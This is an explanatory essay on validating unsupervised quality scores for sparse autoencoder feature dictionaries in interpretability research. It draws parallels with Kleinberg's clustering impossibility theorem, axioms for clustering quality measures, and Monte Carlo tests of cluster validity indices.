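# Can unsupervised measures of feature quality be validated without ground truth?

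## Feature dictionaries, how they are scored, and what validation would need

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, want to break activations into meaningful parts, such as one for French text and another for the name of a city. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called a dictionary. Each direction has a corresponding unit in the SAE, called a latent.

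Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different settings give different dictionaries. In most of machine learning, researchers can in principle choose between models by counting errors on labelled examples, but nobody has a list of the features that a language model really contains. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *SAEBench*, the post that introduced what became the field's standard test suite, that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". Researchers instead rank dictionaries by proxy scores, which are quantities they can measure and hope will correlate with quality. It is not obvious that anyone can check for this correlation without a list of the true features.

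### Superposition

The obvious way to divide an activation into parts is by its individual coordinates, the neurons. In language models this mostly works poorly, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explained this by proposing that a network stores each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and stores more features than the space has dimensions. This is called superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. The overlap between these directions causes interference, because a reading taken along one direction also picks up some of any active feature whose direction overlaps it. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each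 is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions. When features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When features were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

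A single dimension can hold two features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two independent features each take the value 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A rule that takes the positive part of h as the first feature and the negative part as the second fails only when both are present, because h is then 0. At *p* = 0.01 that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the rule recovers 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear rule recovers half, however rare the features are. Features in superposition can therefore sometimes be recovered, given the right directions and a nonlinear step.

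The SAE is based on the unproven hypothesis that large language models store features this way. Elhage and colleagues thought it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Write x for an activation and z for the list of latent values. An encoder turns x into z, and a decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

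x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are fixed offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The columns of D, usually scaled to length 1, are the directions of the dictionary. The number of columns is the dictionary's width, which is normally many times the dimension of x. The trainer chooses the width, so it is little guide to how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million latents for the model Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were live, and they warn against treating such figures as feature counts.

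Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss small. In the basic version the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term penalises latent activity, with a weight λ that the trainer sets. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The variants that followed differ mainly in the rule that decides which latents fire. Some drop the penalty and impose a hard limit of *k* active latents.

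| Variant | Which latents fire | What sets the sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | those with a positive encoder output | the penalty weight λ |
| TopK | the *k* with the largest encoder outputs on each activation | *k*, exactly |
| BatchTopK | the largest across a whole batch, so one activation may use more latents than another | *k*, on average |
| JumpReLU | those above a threshold that each latent learns for itself | a penalty on the number of active latents |
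| Matryoshka | usually as in BatchTopK, but nested portions of the dictionary must each reconstruct x alone, which pushes general concepts into the early latents | as in BatchTopK |

These losses reward accurate, sparse reconstruction, and none has a term that measures whether the learned directions match the true features. Researchers who train with them hope that the true directions are the ones that give such a reconstruction.

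### L0, explained variance and the trade-off between them

Two numbers summarise how far an SAE has met that request. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one activation, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Explained variance measures the reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, define it as

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that returned x̄ for every token would score 0. The name does not always stand for the same formula. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the variance of the error in the numerator instead of its mean square, and this version forgives an SAE whose reconstructions are all off by the same fixed vector.

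Sparsity and reconstruction quality trade off, since an SAE with more active latents can generally reconstruct x more closely. Researchers therefore train SAEs at several levels of L0, plot reconstruction quality against sparsity, and judge one design better than another if its curve is higher. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) observes that most of the literature treats the level of L0 itself as a neutral choice. Researchers understandably rely on these two measures, which take little compute, need no labels, and are close to what training already optimises. Some early evidence also supported the practice. In the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an SAE trained on toy data built from known directions approximately recovered those directions. The report describes this as slightly surprising, because it had seemed plausible that an SAE would reconstruct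 well and still miss the features.

An SAE can score well on sparsity and reconstruction without learning informative features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a limiting case in which an SAE has unlimited width, only one latent fires at a time, and the latents are spread densely through the space. Every activation then has a latent almost exactly on top of it, so L0 is 1 and the reconstruction is perfect, but the dictionary reveals nothing about the structure of the activations. In the full SAEBench paper, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call a good trade-off curve between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient", and note that it had nevertheless become the main evidence offered for new designs.

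### Three things "the true features" could mean

A feature dictionary can be wrong in more than one way, because people mean different things by a model's "true features".

On one reading, features are the directions that generated the activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) contrasts the loose use of "feature" in interpretability with causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning that assumes hidden factors produce the data and studies whether they can be recovered. Such factors exist in synthetic data because the experimenter specified them, but in a language model their existence is an assumption.

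*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, by researchers at Apollo Research, is instead about the units the model uses in its own computation. These may differ from the structure in its activations. Suppose a network's two inputs always fall on a complicated curve, but the network treats them as unrelated. An SAE could find the curve in the activations even though the network doesn't use it.

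*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, uses "feature" to mean any representation in the model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. Elhage and colleagues considered a similar definition but hesitated because a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might depend on a chemical structure that no human yet understands.

The Apollo post has a small example in which these readings differ. A model represents four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and that later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with the latents *blue*, *red*, *square* and *circle* reconstructs every activation perfectly with two active latents. A dictionary with one latent for each kind of object does so with only one. The second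 dictionary therefore ranks higher on sparsity and reconstruction, although it contains neither the generating directions nor the units that the later layers use. An autointerp score, which measures how well a language model can predict a latent's firing from a written description of it, would not correct this ranking, because "fires on red squares" is as good a description as "fires on red things".

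The example does not show that SAEs always learn compounds. In the discussion under the post, a co-author granted that when several features are active at once on each side, separate latents can give the sparser code, and a well-tuned SAE would then learn those latents. But the model might still be using the compounds in that case, and no one could tell from the activations of a single layer.

A commenter in the same discussion disagreed, arguing that a dictionary that finds the right features but breaks them down differently from the model can still be useful, and that the model's later computations may reveal its own breakdown. One author answered that the same argument would justify using the raw neurons, which also contain everything the model represents, and that the whole purpose was to find the right breakdown. The commenter called this a fair point but replied that concepts are much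 harder to read off neurons. On the commenter's view, the model does not use concepts like red or square to begin with, and an interpreter's job is to translate its representations into human terms. The author's objection holds if the goal is to learn how the model computes, but it is weaker if the goal is only a readable inventory of what the model represents.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same organism as organs, cells or molecules without asking which description is the real one. Williams and colleagues think a decomposition should be judged by how well it serves its purpose, such as prediction, control or detecting deception. If they are right, a dictionary's quality can only be assessed for a specified use.

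### Measuring a dictionary against known features

When the directions that generated the data are known, the usual measure of how well the learned directions match them is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). An algorithm pairs learned and true directions one to one to maximize their total absolute cosine similarity, and the MCC is the average similarity over the pairs.

Take two true features at right angles, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and an SAE that has learned the directions (0.96, 0.28) and (0.80, 0.60). The similarities are:

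| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Latent 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Pairing latent 1 with A and latent 2 with B gives (0.96 + 0.60)/2 = 0.78. The opposite pairing gives (0.28 + 0.80)/2 = 0.54. The MCC is the higher of the two, 0.78. If each latent were matched to its nearest feature instead, both would be matched to A and the average would be 0.88, even though the dictionary has no good direction for B.

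In the coloured-shapes example, if the four generating directions are at right angles, each whole-object latent has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with its colour and with its shape. The whole-object dictionary therefore has an MCC of 0.71, while the dictionary of separate colours and shapes has an MCC of 1. Ranking the dictionaries by MCC gives the correct order, unlike ranking them by sparsity and reconstruction.

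Even when the true features are known, there is more than one way to score errors, and the MCC's way has quirks of its own. With the features A and B above, a dictionary whose two latents both point along the diagonal scores 0.71 even though it recovers neither feature, while a dictionary with two copies of A recovers A exactly but scores only 0.50. The MCC also compares only directions, so it does not penalize a latent that has the right direction but fires on the wrong tokens.

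### What validating a score requires

A score used to rank dictionaries must be reliable, discriminating, and valid. It is reliable if scoring the same dictionary on a different random sample of text gives nearly the same number. It is discriminating if it separates good dictionaries from bad ones by more than its own noise. If a rerun typically moves a score by 0.02, a difference of 0.01 between two SAEs does not show that one is better. The score is valid if it tracks the quality it is meant to measure.

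Anyone with a dictionary and some computing time can check a score's reliability. They can also check its discrimination, in the limited sense of whether it distinguishes between dictionaries. Neither check shows that the score measures anything meaningful. For example, the first coordinate of the first latent's direction is the same every time it is computed and differs between almost any two dictionaries, but it is worthless as a score. Chanin (2026) makes the same point about arbitrary functions of the latents in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the SAEBench scores.

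Only validity needs an outside standard, and the standard depends on which true features are meant. If they are the directions that generated the data, researchers can use synthetic data and compute an MCC, but the features then belong to an artificial generator and not to a language model. If they are human concepts, researchers need labelled text or human judges. If they are the units of the model's own computation, researchers have to change a latent and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Meeting one standard does not imply meeting another. Shi and colleagues point out, for example, that recovering a direction does not by itself establish how the network uses it.

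Clustering is an older field with the same problem. A clustering algorithm sorts data points into groups without labels, and changing the algorithm or the number of groups can sort the same points differently. Statisticians developed numerical scores for clusterings, called validity indices, some computed from the data alone and others using known labels. They then had to evaluate the scores themselves. Clustering is also mathematically related to SAEs. If exactly one latent fires on each activation, its value must be 1, and dictionary vectors can have any length, then the reconstruction is a single dictionary vector. The best choice is the nearest one, and minimising the squared error is exactly the objective of k-means, the best-known clustering method.

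## Kleinberg's impossibility theorem and the quality scores that escape it

Clustering theorists studied requirements for algorithms before they studied requirements for the scores that rate the algorithms' output. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered any function *f* that takes only the distances between *n* points and returns a partition, which places each point in exactly one group. The function also determines the number of groups. Kleinberg proposed three requirements for *f*, where d(i, j) is the distance between points i and j.

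- *Scale-invariance*: f(αd) = f(d) for all distances d and every α > 0. Switching from metres to centimetres does not change the groups.
- *Richness*: for every partition of the points, there are some distances d for which f returns it.
- *Consistency*: suppose f(d) = Γ, and the distances d′ are no larger than d for pairs in the same group of Γ and no smaller for pairs in different groups. Then f(d′) = Γ. Tightening the groups and moving them apart does not change the answer.

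Each requirement looks mild, but Kleinberg proved that no function meets all three.

### The contradiction on three points

Suppose some f meets all three. By richness, some distances make it return three singletons, {1}, {2}, {3}. Say the largest is 10. By consistency, increasing the distances between separate groups doesn't change the output, so f must return three singletons whenever all the distances are 10 or more.

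Richness also implies that some other distances make f return {1, 2}, {3}. Suppose that d(1,2) is 1 in that case and the other two distances are at most 5. Consistency then requires f to return {1, 2}, {3} whenever d(1,2) is at most 1 and the other two are at least 5.

If the distances are 1, 5 and 5, f must return {1, 2}, {3}. Multiplying them by 10 gives 10, 50 and 50, for which f must return three singletons. But scale-invariance requires the same answer for both, so f cannot exist. The particular numbers don't matter, because a large enough multiplier will always raise the distances past the threshold for singletons.

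The same conflict arises for any number of points whenever one possible output refines another, meaning that every group in the first lies inside a group in the second. Kleinberg proved that if f is scale-invariant and consistent, none of its possible outputs refines another. A collection of partitions with this property is called an antichain. He also proved the converse, that every antichain is the full set of outputs of some scale-invariant and consistent function. Three points have five partitions, and the largest antichain among them contains the three that pair two points and leave the third alone. A scale-invariant and consistent function can therefore return at most three of the five.

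Single-linkage clustering can satisfy any two of the requirements together, depending on when it stops. It starts with every point in its own group and merges groups by linking the closest pairs of points first.

| Single-linkage stops | Requirement it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| when a set number of groups remains | richness | told to return two groups, it never returns three singletons |
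| before the first link longer than a fixed length r | scale-invariance | with r = 2, distances 1, 5, 5 give {1, 2}, {3}, but 10, 50, 50 give three singletons |
| before the first link longer than a fixed fraction of the largest distance | consistency | with a fraction of ½, distances 3, 3, 3 give three singletons, but 3, 3, 6 give a single group |

In the last row, stretching one distance from 3 to 6 moves two separate groups further apart, which consistency permits. But it also raises the cutoff from 1.5 to 3, so all the points merge into one cluster.

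k-means, the clustering method most closely related to SAEs, does worse than single-linkage. It takes the number of groups as given, so it is not rich, and Kleinberg showed that it also violates consistency.

### Is consistency a reasonable demand?

Most critics of the theorem object to its consistency axiom. Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, drew a data set with six good groups, then moved the groups apart unevenly until they formed three widely separated pairs. Consistency applies to this change, so an algorithm that returned the six groups before must still return them, although three groups would now be the more natural answer.

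The transformation can also split a group. If distances within each half of the group shrink far more than distances between the halves, the result can be two obvious groups that a consistent algorithm has to ignore, as Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) makes the same complaint and proposes a weaker requirement that avoids the problem. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) calls consistency self-contradictory on its own. That is too strong if taken literally, since single-linkage with a set number of groups satisfies consistency. The complaint is better understood as an argument that consistency is undesirable, because the transformation is supposed to strengthen the evidence for a clustering but can strengthen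 the evidence for a different one more.

Kleinberg read the theorem as a description of trade-offs, and as a way to classify algorithms by which requirement they give up.

### Axioms for the score instead of the algorithm

Ackerman and Ben-David thought that the impossibility came largely from placing requirements on algorithms. They instead placed requirements on quality measures, where a quality measure is a function m(C, d) that takes a clustering C and the distances d and returns a number. If higher numbers are better, their axioms are as follows.

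- *Scale-invariance*: m(C, αd) = m(C, d) for every α > 0.
- *Consistency*: if d′ tightens the groups of C and moves them apart, in Kleinberg's sense, then m(C, d′) ≥ m(C, d).
- *Richness*: every non-trivial clustering is the best-scoring one for some d. The trivial clusterings are the single group and the all-singletons partition.
- *Isomorphism invariance*: the score depends on the distances and not on the identity of the points.

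They added the fourth because the first three admit absurd scores, such as one that doubles whenever two particular points are in different groups.

The important change is to consistency, which in Kleinberg's version requires the old clustering to remain the best one after the distances change, but in the version for scores requires only that the old clustering's score not fall. When the six groups move into three pairs, the score of the six-way clustering may stay the same or rise while the score of the three-way clustering rises above it. Leaving out the trivial clusterings would not by itself have removed the conflict, because {1, 2}, {3}, {4} refines {1, 2}, {3, 4} and neither is trivial.

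This is compatible with Kleinberg's theorem, which restricts rules for choosing a clustering but allows coherent scores. Picking the best-scoring clustering is one such rule. If the score meets these axioms, the rule is scale-invariant and can return every non-trivial partition, so with four or more points the antichain result implies that it violates Kleinberg's consistency axiom.

To show that their axioms are compatible, Ackerman and Ben-David gave a score that satisfies them, called Relative Margin. Choose one point from each group as its centre. For every other point, compute

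(distance to the centre of its own group) / (distance to the nearest other centre)

and average these ratios. The Relative Margin is the smallest average that any choice of centres gives, and lower is better, so the inequality in the consistency axiom turns round.

Scale-invariance holds because a common factor cancels in each ratio. For consistency, each ratio divides a distance within a group by a distance between groups. A consistent change cannot raise distances within groups or lower distances between them, so no ratio rises for any choice of centres, and neither does the smallest average. Richness holds because we can set all distances within the groups of the desired clustering to 1 and all others to 10. That clustering then has a margin of 0.1, and no clustering can do better.

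The published consistency proof fails under the paper's own definition of the margin, which uses the closest and second-closest centres to each point, whichever groups they belong to. Take the groups {a, x}, {b} and {c}, with d(a,x) = 5, d(x,b) = 1, d(x,c) = 2, d(a,b) = d(a,c) = 6 and d(b,c) = 3. The margin is 1/2. Raising d(x,b) to 2 only moves two groups apart, which should not worsen the margin, but it worsens to 5/6. Using each point's own centre, as above, removes the problem.

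The other detail concerns richness. With distances of exactly 1 and 10, a rival grouping that breaks one group into single points can tie with the intended grouping at 0.1, because those points are their own centres and drop out of the average. Slightly uneven distances break the tie. For {1, 2}, {3, 4}, if the distances within groups stay at 1, with d(1,4) = d(2,3) = 11 and d(1,3) = d(2,4) = 10, the margin is 1/11 and no rival gets below 1/10.

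### Satisfying the axioms does not make a score correct

Ackerman and Ben-David gave other scores that meet the same axioms. One of them, Weakest Link, takes the longest step needed to travel between points in the same group without leaving the group, and divides it by the shortest distance between groups. A lower score is again better.

Most people would split four points on a line, at 0, 1, 10 and 12, into the pairs {0, 1} and {10, 12}. The two scores give the following values.

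| | {0, 1}, {10, 12} | {0, 1}, {10}, {12} |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Margin | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Weakest Link | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Weakest Link ranks the two pairs first. Relative Margin ranks the split version first, because the points at 10 and 12 become their own centres and their comparatively loose pairing no longer counts towards the score. Both scores are scale-invariant, consistent, rich and unaffected by labels, but they rank these clusterings of the same four points differently.

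Ackerman and Ben-David wanted every reasonable measure to satisfy their axioms and clearly unreasonable ones to fail them, but they conceded that without a definition of clustering they could only check this on examples. They did not claim that the axioms single out a correct score. They verified that the internal indices that had performed best in an earlier simulation study satisfy the axioms, but that study measured performance against known groups, which are not part of the axioms.

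### Repairs that turn on the number of groups

*A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (Zadeh and Ben-David, 2009) keeps the algorithm as the object of study but gives it the number of groups as an input. Richness then requires only that every partition into that many groups is a possible output. No partition refines a different one with the same number of groups, so the source of the contradiction disappears, and single-linkage meets all the requirements. An algorithm that minimises the total distance within groups also meets them, so the revised axioms do not determine a single method. Zadeh and Ben-David had to add further properties to make single-linkage the only algorithm that qualifies.

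*Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) uses the data to determine the number of groups. Let OPT(g) be the lowest cost of any clustering into g groups, under a cost function such as that of k-means. The paper defines the natural number of groups as the g that maximises OPT(g − 1)/OPT(g), a version of the "elbow" rule that practitioners already use. Its refined consistency requires the clustering to stay the same after a consistent change to the data only if the change leaves this number the same.

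Single-linkage satisfies the refined axioms. k-means satisfies them on well-separated, balanced data, but not in general. It is sufficient that every point is more than 5.3 times as far from the other centres as from its own, and that no group is more than 1.5 times as large as another. k-means violates Kleinberg's original axiom however well separated the groups are, which Cohen-Addad and colleagues take as evidence that the axiom was the wrong requirement. They also consider Ackerman and Ben-David's axiom too weak, because it doesn't require the best clustering to stay best. That criticism seems fair if a score is meant to select a clustering, but less so if it is meant to describe how convincing a given clustering is.

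Kuroda and colleagues avoided choosing a number of groups by considering methods that output a hierarchy of nested groups. For these methods, natural counterparts of the three requirements are compatible, and uncountably many methods satisfy them. The methods differ a great deal, but their hierarchies all include the groups that are sufficiently well separated. However, any rule for cutting the hierarchy into a single partition is again subject to Kleinberg's theorem.

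### Refinement preference

Ackerman and Ben-David explained why an obvious candidate for a quality score, the objective function that an algorithm minimises, usually cannot compare clusterings with different numbers of groups. They call a measure refinement-preferring if every clustering that has a non-trivial refinement has a refinement that scores strictly better. Such a measure cannot be rich, because a clustering with a non-trivial refinement never scores best.

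The squared error of k-means on the four points above shows the pattern. The last column gives the explained variance when each group's average replaces its points.

| Groups | Lowest squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.978 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

The error falls to zero when every point is its own group. The elbow rule selects two groups here because the error shrinks by a factor of 45 from one group to two and by a factor of 5 from two to three. But this choice requires an additional rule about how much improvement justifies another group, and that rule does not follow from the error itself.

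Ackerman and Ben-David considered normalising the score by dividing the cost of putting everything in one group by the cost of the clustering being evaluated. This makes the score scale-invariant, but finer divisions still score better. For k-means, the normalised score equals 1/(1 − explained variance), so it ranks clusterings exactly as explained variance does. Ackerman and Ben-David concluded that anyone using such a measure has to fix the number of groups first.

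### Why reconstruction error cannot choose a dictionary's width or L0

A similar bias affects dictionaries. Suppose that an ideal encoder finds the best possible code for every activation, so that the error of a dictionary D with at most *k* active latents is

E(D, k) = mean over x of the minimum of ‖x − Dz‖², over all z with at most k non-zero entries.

With ideal coding, raising *k* cannot increase E, because every code that was allowed before is still allowed. Widening D by one direction cannot increase it either, because the encoder can set the new latent to zero and use the old code. The same holds for the basic training loss with its penalty λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), since an unused latent adds nothing to the penalty. Choosing the width or *k* by minimising the error therefore leads to the largest value available.

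The added direction need not be a true feature. Let the true features be A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), both active in the activation (3, 4). With *k* = 1, the best reconstruction from a dictionary of A and B is 4B, which leaves a squared error of 9. Adding the compound direction (0.6, 0.8) reduces the error to 0. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) similarly traces feature splitting in wide SAEs to the dictionary learning objective. In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, and the paper explains why the objective allows this to continue indefinitely.

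Trained SAEs can follow the same pattern closely. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained TopK SAEs on synthetic activations in which 22 features were well represented. It counted a feature as recovered if at least one learned direction had cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with it. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| k | Reconstruction error | Share of features recovered |
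|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

Someone choosing *k* by reconstruction error would pick the SAE that recovered a ninth of the features over the one that recovered all of them. This is one small synthetic model, and the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere, but the error changes in the direction the argument predicts.

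Real encoders are not ideal, so the argument holds for them only approximately. An SAE computes its code in one pass, with a linear map and a simple nonlinear step, instead of searching for the best code. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder must fall short of optimal sparse coding, even in settings where an exact method would recover the codes. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that this shortfall, the amortisation gap, vanishes only if the encoder is sufficiently flexible and well trained.

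One consequence appears when someone changes *k* after training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that the error of a TopK SAE falls slightly as *k* rises past its training value, then becomes substantially worse. The encoder never learned to set values for the additional latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used an encoder based on matching pursuit, a classical procedure that adds one direction at a time to account for what the earlier ones left over. Its error falls with every step, which theory guarantees for this procedure but not for other SAEs.

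So a larger *k* or a wider dictionary can have a higher error in practice. This rise comes from the limits of the encoder or its training, so it is no reason to trust the error as a guide to the right size. A better encoder would remove the rise whether or not the additional latents corresponded to anything in the model.

A score can avoid the bias if it charges for size. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) treated the choice of width and sparsity as a problem of minimum description length (MDL), in which the best model is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applied the idea to SAEs. For a dictionary of width W whose latent values take B bits each, the code for one activation needs at most about

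L0 × (B + log₂ W) bits.

Encoding each active latent in a dictionary of width W takes B bits for its value and log₂ W bits to identify it. With B = 7, W = 16,384 and an L0 of 50, the code is 1,050 bits long. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, so at equal reconstruction error the wider dictionary has the shorter code only if its L0 falls to 47 or less. Code length therefore depends on a trade-off between width and sparsity, and the optimum need not lie at either extreme.

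Penalising size removes the preference for large dictionaries, but the optimum can still be the wrong dictionary. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the formula with B = 7 gives 18 bits for the dictionary of separate colours and shapes and 9 bits for the wrong dictionary, the one of whole objects.

### How much of the clustering theory carries over

Kleinberg's theorem does not apply directly to dictionaries, because a dictionary is not a partition. Several latents fire on one activation, each with its own strength, and the same latent fires on activations that otherwise have little in common. An SAE also uses the activations themselves, not just the distances between them. The SAE divides the data into groups only in the extreme case where each activation has one active latent, with value 1. In that case, a procedure that also chose the width automatically would be a clustering function,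 and the theorem would constrain it.

Some of Kleinberg's requirements apply to dictionaries better than others. Scale-invariance applies without changes. Explained variance is scale-invariant, but squared error and training with a fixed penalty weight λ are not. If every activation and its code double, the squared error quadruples while the penalty only doubles, so the same λ produces less sparsity. λ therefore sets a fixed length scale, like the cutoff r in single-linkage.

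Richness would require every dictionary, of any width, to be the best one for some set of activations. Reconstruction error under ideal coding fails this requirement because adding a direction to a dictionary never increases its error. Comparing only dictionaries of equal width and equal L0 removes this bias toward wider dictionaries, just as fixing the number of groups does in clustering. Even then, several dictionaries may be equally good, which is a separate problem of identifiability.

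Consistency is the hardest axiom to translate, because it is unclear what change to the activations should make a dictionary score better. One candidate is to move every activation part of the way towards its reconstruction. This change cannot increase the dictionary's squared error, so squared error satisfies the weak form of consistency that Ackerman and Ben-David used. A rival dictionary might fit the altered activations even better, so it is as debatable here as it was for clusters whether the original should also remain the *best* one.

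Nobody appears to have published a set of axioms for dictionary scores in the sense of Ackerman and Ben-David. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a theorem about when SAE codes are nearly unique, which is a different question. Axioms do exist for sparseness, one ingredient of the scores, and *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Sparseness-Enforcing Projections* (2016) points out that L0 fails published requirements for measuring it. For example, the latent values (5, 0, 0, 0) have an L0 of 1, but adding only 0.01 to each value raises it to 4.

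Zhang and Wang (2026) come closest to an axiomatic treatment in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They derive five criteria from the purpose of a dictionary, which they take to be explaining a model's behaviour in units that people can understand. Four of the criteria follow from the ideal of a one-to-one correspondence between latents and the concepts to be explained: no two latents share a concept, every concept has a latent, no latent mixes concepts, and no latent goes unused. The fifth, that few latents fire on any one input, comes from the limits of human readers.

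These criteria are requirements on a dictionary, and they don't specify how a score should respond when the activations or the dictionary change. The first four can all be met only when the dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are concepts. With fewer latents, some concept has no latent or some latent covers several concepts, and with more, some latents are unused or redundant. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that for a language model neither the set of concepts nor its relation to the latents is fully observable, so they use proxies, including reconstruction quality as a stand-in for covering every concept.

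## How clustering researchers tested their own quality scores

Many scores satisfy the axioms, and two of them gave different best groupings for four points on a line. Clustering researchers therefore also tested scores by experiment. They made artificial data with known groups, clustered the data in several ways, and checked whether each score rated the clusterings closest to the known groups highest.

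Such a test needs two kinds of score. An internal validity index uses only the data and the clustering, while an external validity index compares the clustering with known groups, so it requires ground truth. A common external index is the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs of points that both clusterings group together or both separate. The adjusted version corrects for the agreement expected from random groupings, so 1 means identical clusterings and 0 means agreement at chance level.

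### The silhouette and a case it gets wrong

The silhouette is one of the best-known internal indices. For a point i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other points in its own group. Let b(i) be its average distance to the points of another group, taking whichever group makes this average smallest. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

and the silhouette of the clustering is the average of s(i) over all points. It lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

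In a hypothetical example, twelve points lie in two parallel rows of six, with neighbours in a row 1 apart and the rows 2 apart. Each row came from its own source, so grouping by row is correct. A rival grouping cuts both rows in the middle to make two compact blocks. For a point at the end of a row, the correct grouping gives a = 3 and b = 3.42, so s = 0.12. The rival gives a = 2.01 and b = 4.24, so s = 0.53. Averaged over all twelve points, the correct grouping scores 0.23 and the wrong one 0.40. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings is −0.10, slightly worse than chance.

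The silhouette gives the wrong result because it averages distances across the whole group. The distance between the ends of a long group lowers its score, even if every point in the group has a close neighbour.

Other internal indices weigh the compactness of groups against their separation in different ways. The table gives their values for the same twelve points.

| Index | What it measures | Better | By row (correct) | Cut in half (wrong) |
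|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | as defined above | higher | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Calinski–Harabasz | squared spread of the group centres over squared spread within groups, adjusted for the number of groups | higher | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| Davies–Bouldin | average radii of two groups, added and divided by the distance between their centres; each group counts with its worst partner | lower | 1.50 | 0.85 |
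| Gamma | how often a pair from different groups is closer together than a pair from the same group | lower | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| C-index | total distance within groups, on a scale from the smallest to the largest total that as many pairs could have | lower | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Dunn | smallest distance between groups over largest distance within a group | higher | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Apart from Weakest Link, only Dunn gives the correct grouping a better score, and the margin is small. Weakest Link, which comes from the axiomatic work, gives it a clearly better score (0.5 against 2, where lower is better) because the measure depends on the longest step inside a group and ignores the group's length.

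The Calinski–Harabasz index is a close relative of explained variance. With N points in K groups and an explained variance of V, it equals

V/(1 − V) × (N − K)/(K − 1).

For a fixed number of groups, the index therefore ranks clusterings exactly as explained variance does. The second factor is a penalty for additional groups. This penalty is a convention, and it does not always agree with the elbow rule. For the earlier points at 0, 1, 10 and 12, the index is higher for three groups than for two (112 against 88), but the elbow rule gives two.

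### Tests on planted clusters

Milligan (1981), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Thirty Internal Criterion Measures for Cluster Analysis*, generated data with cohesive, well-isolated groups and clustered it with four hierarchical methods. He then compared 30 internal indices with two external ones, which measured how well the clustering recovered the planted groups. Some internal indices tracked this recovery closely enough that he thought they appeared valid.

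Four years later, *An Examination of Procedures for Determining the Number of Clusters in a Data Set* (Milligan and Cooper, 1985) tested 30 such procedures. It used 108 artificial data sets, each with two to five non-overlapping clusters, and four hierarchical clustering methods, for a total of 432 test cases. Some procedures worked fairly well, but others did so badly that Milligan and Cooper doubted they had any validity. The Calinski–Harabasz index came first, and the C-index and Gamma were in the top five. More than 25 years later, *An extensive comparative study of cluster validity indices* (Arbelaitz, Gurrutxaga and colleagues, 2013) found that the 1985 study was still the most cited comparison in the field.

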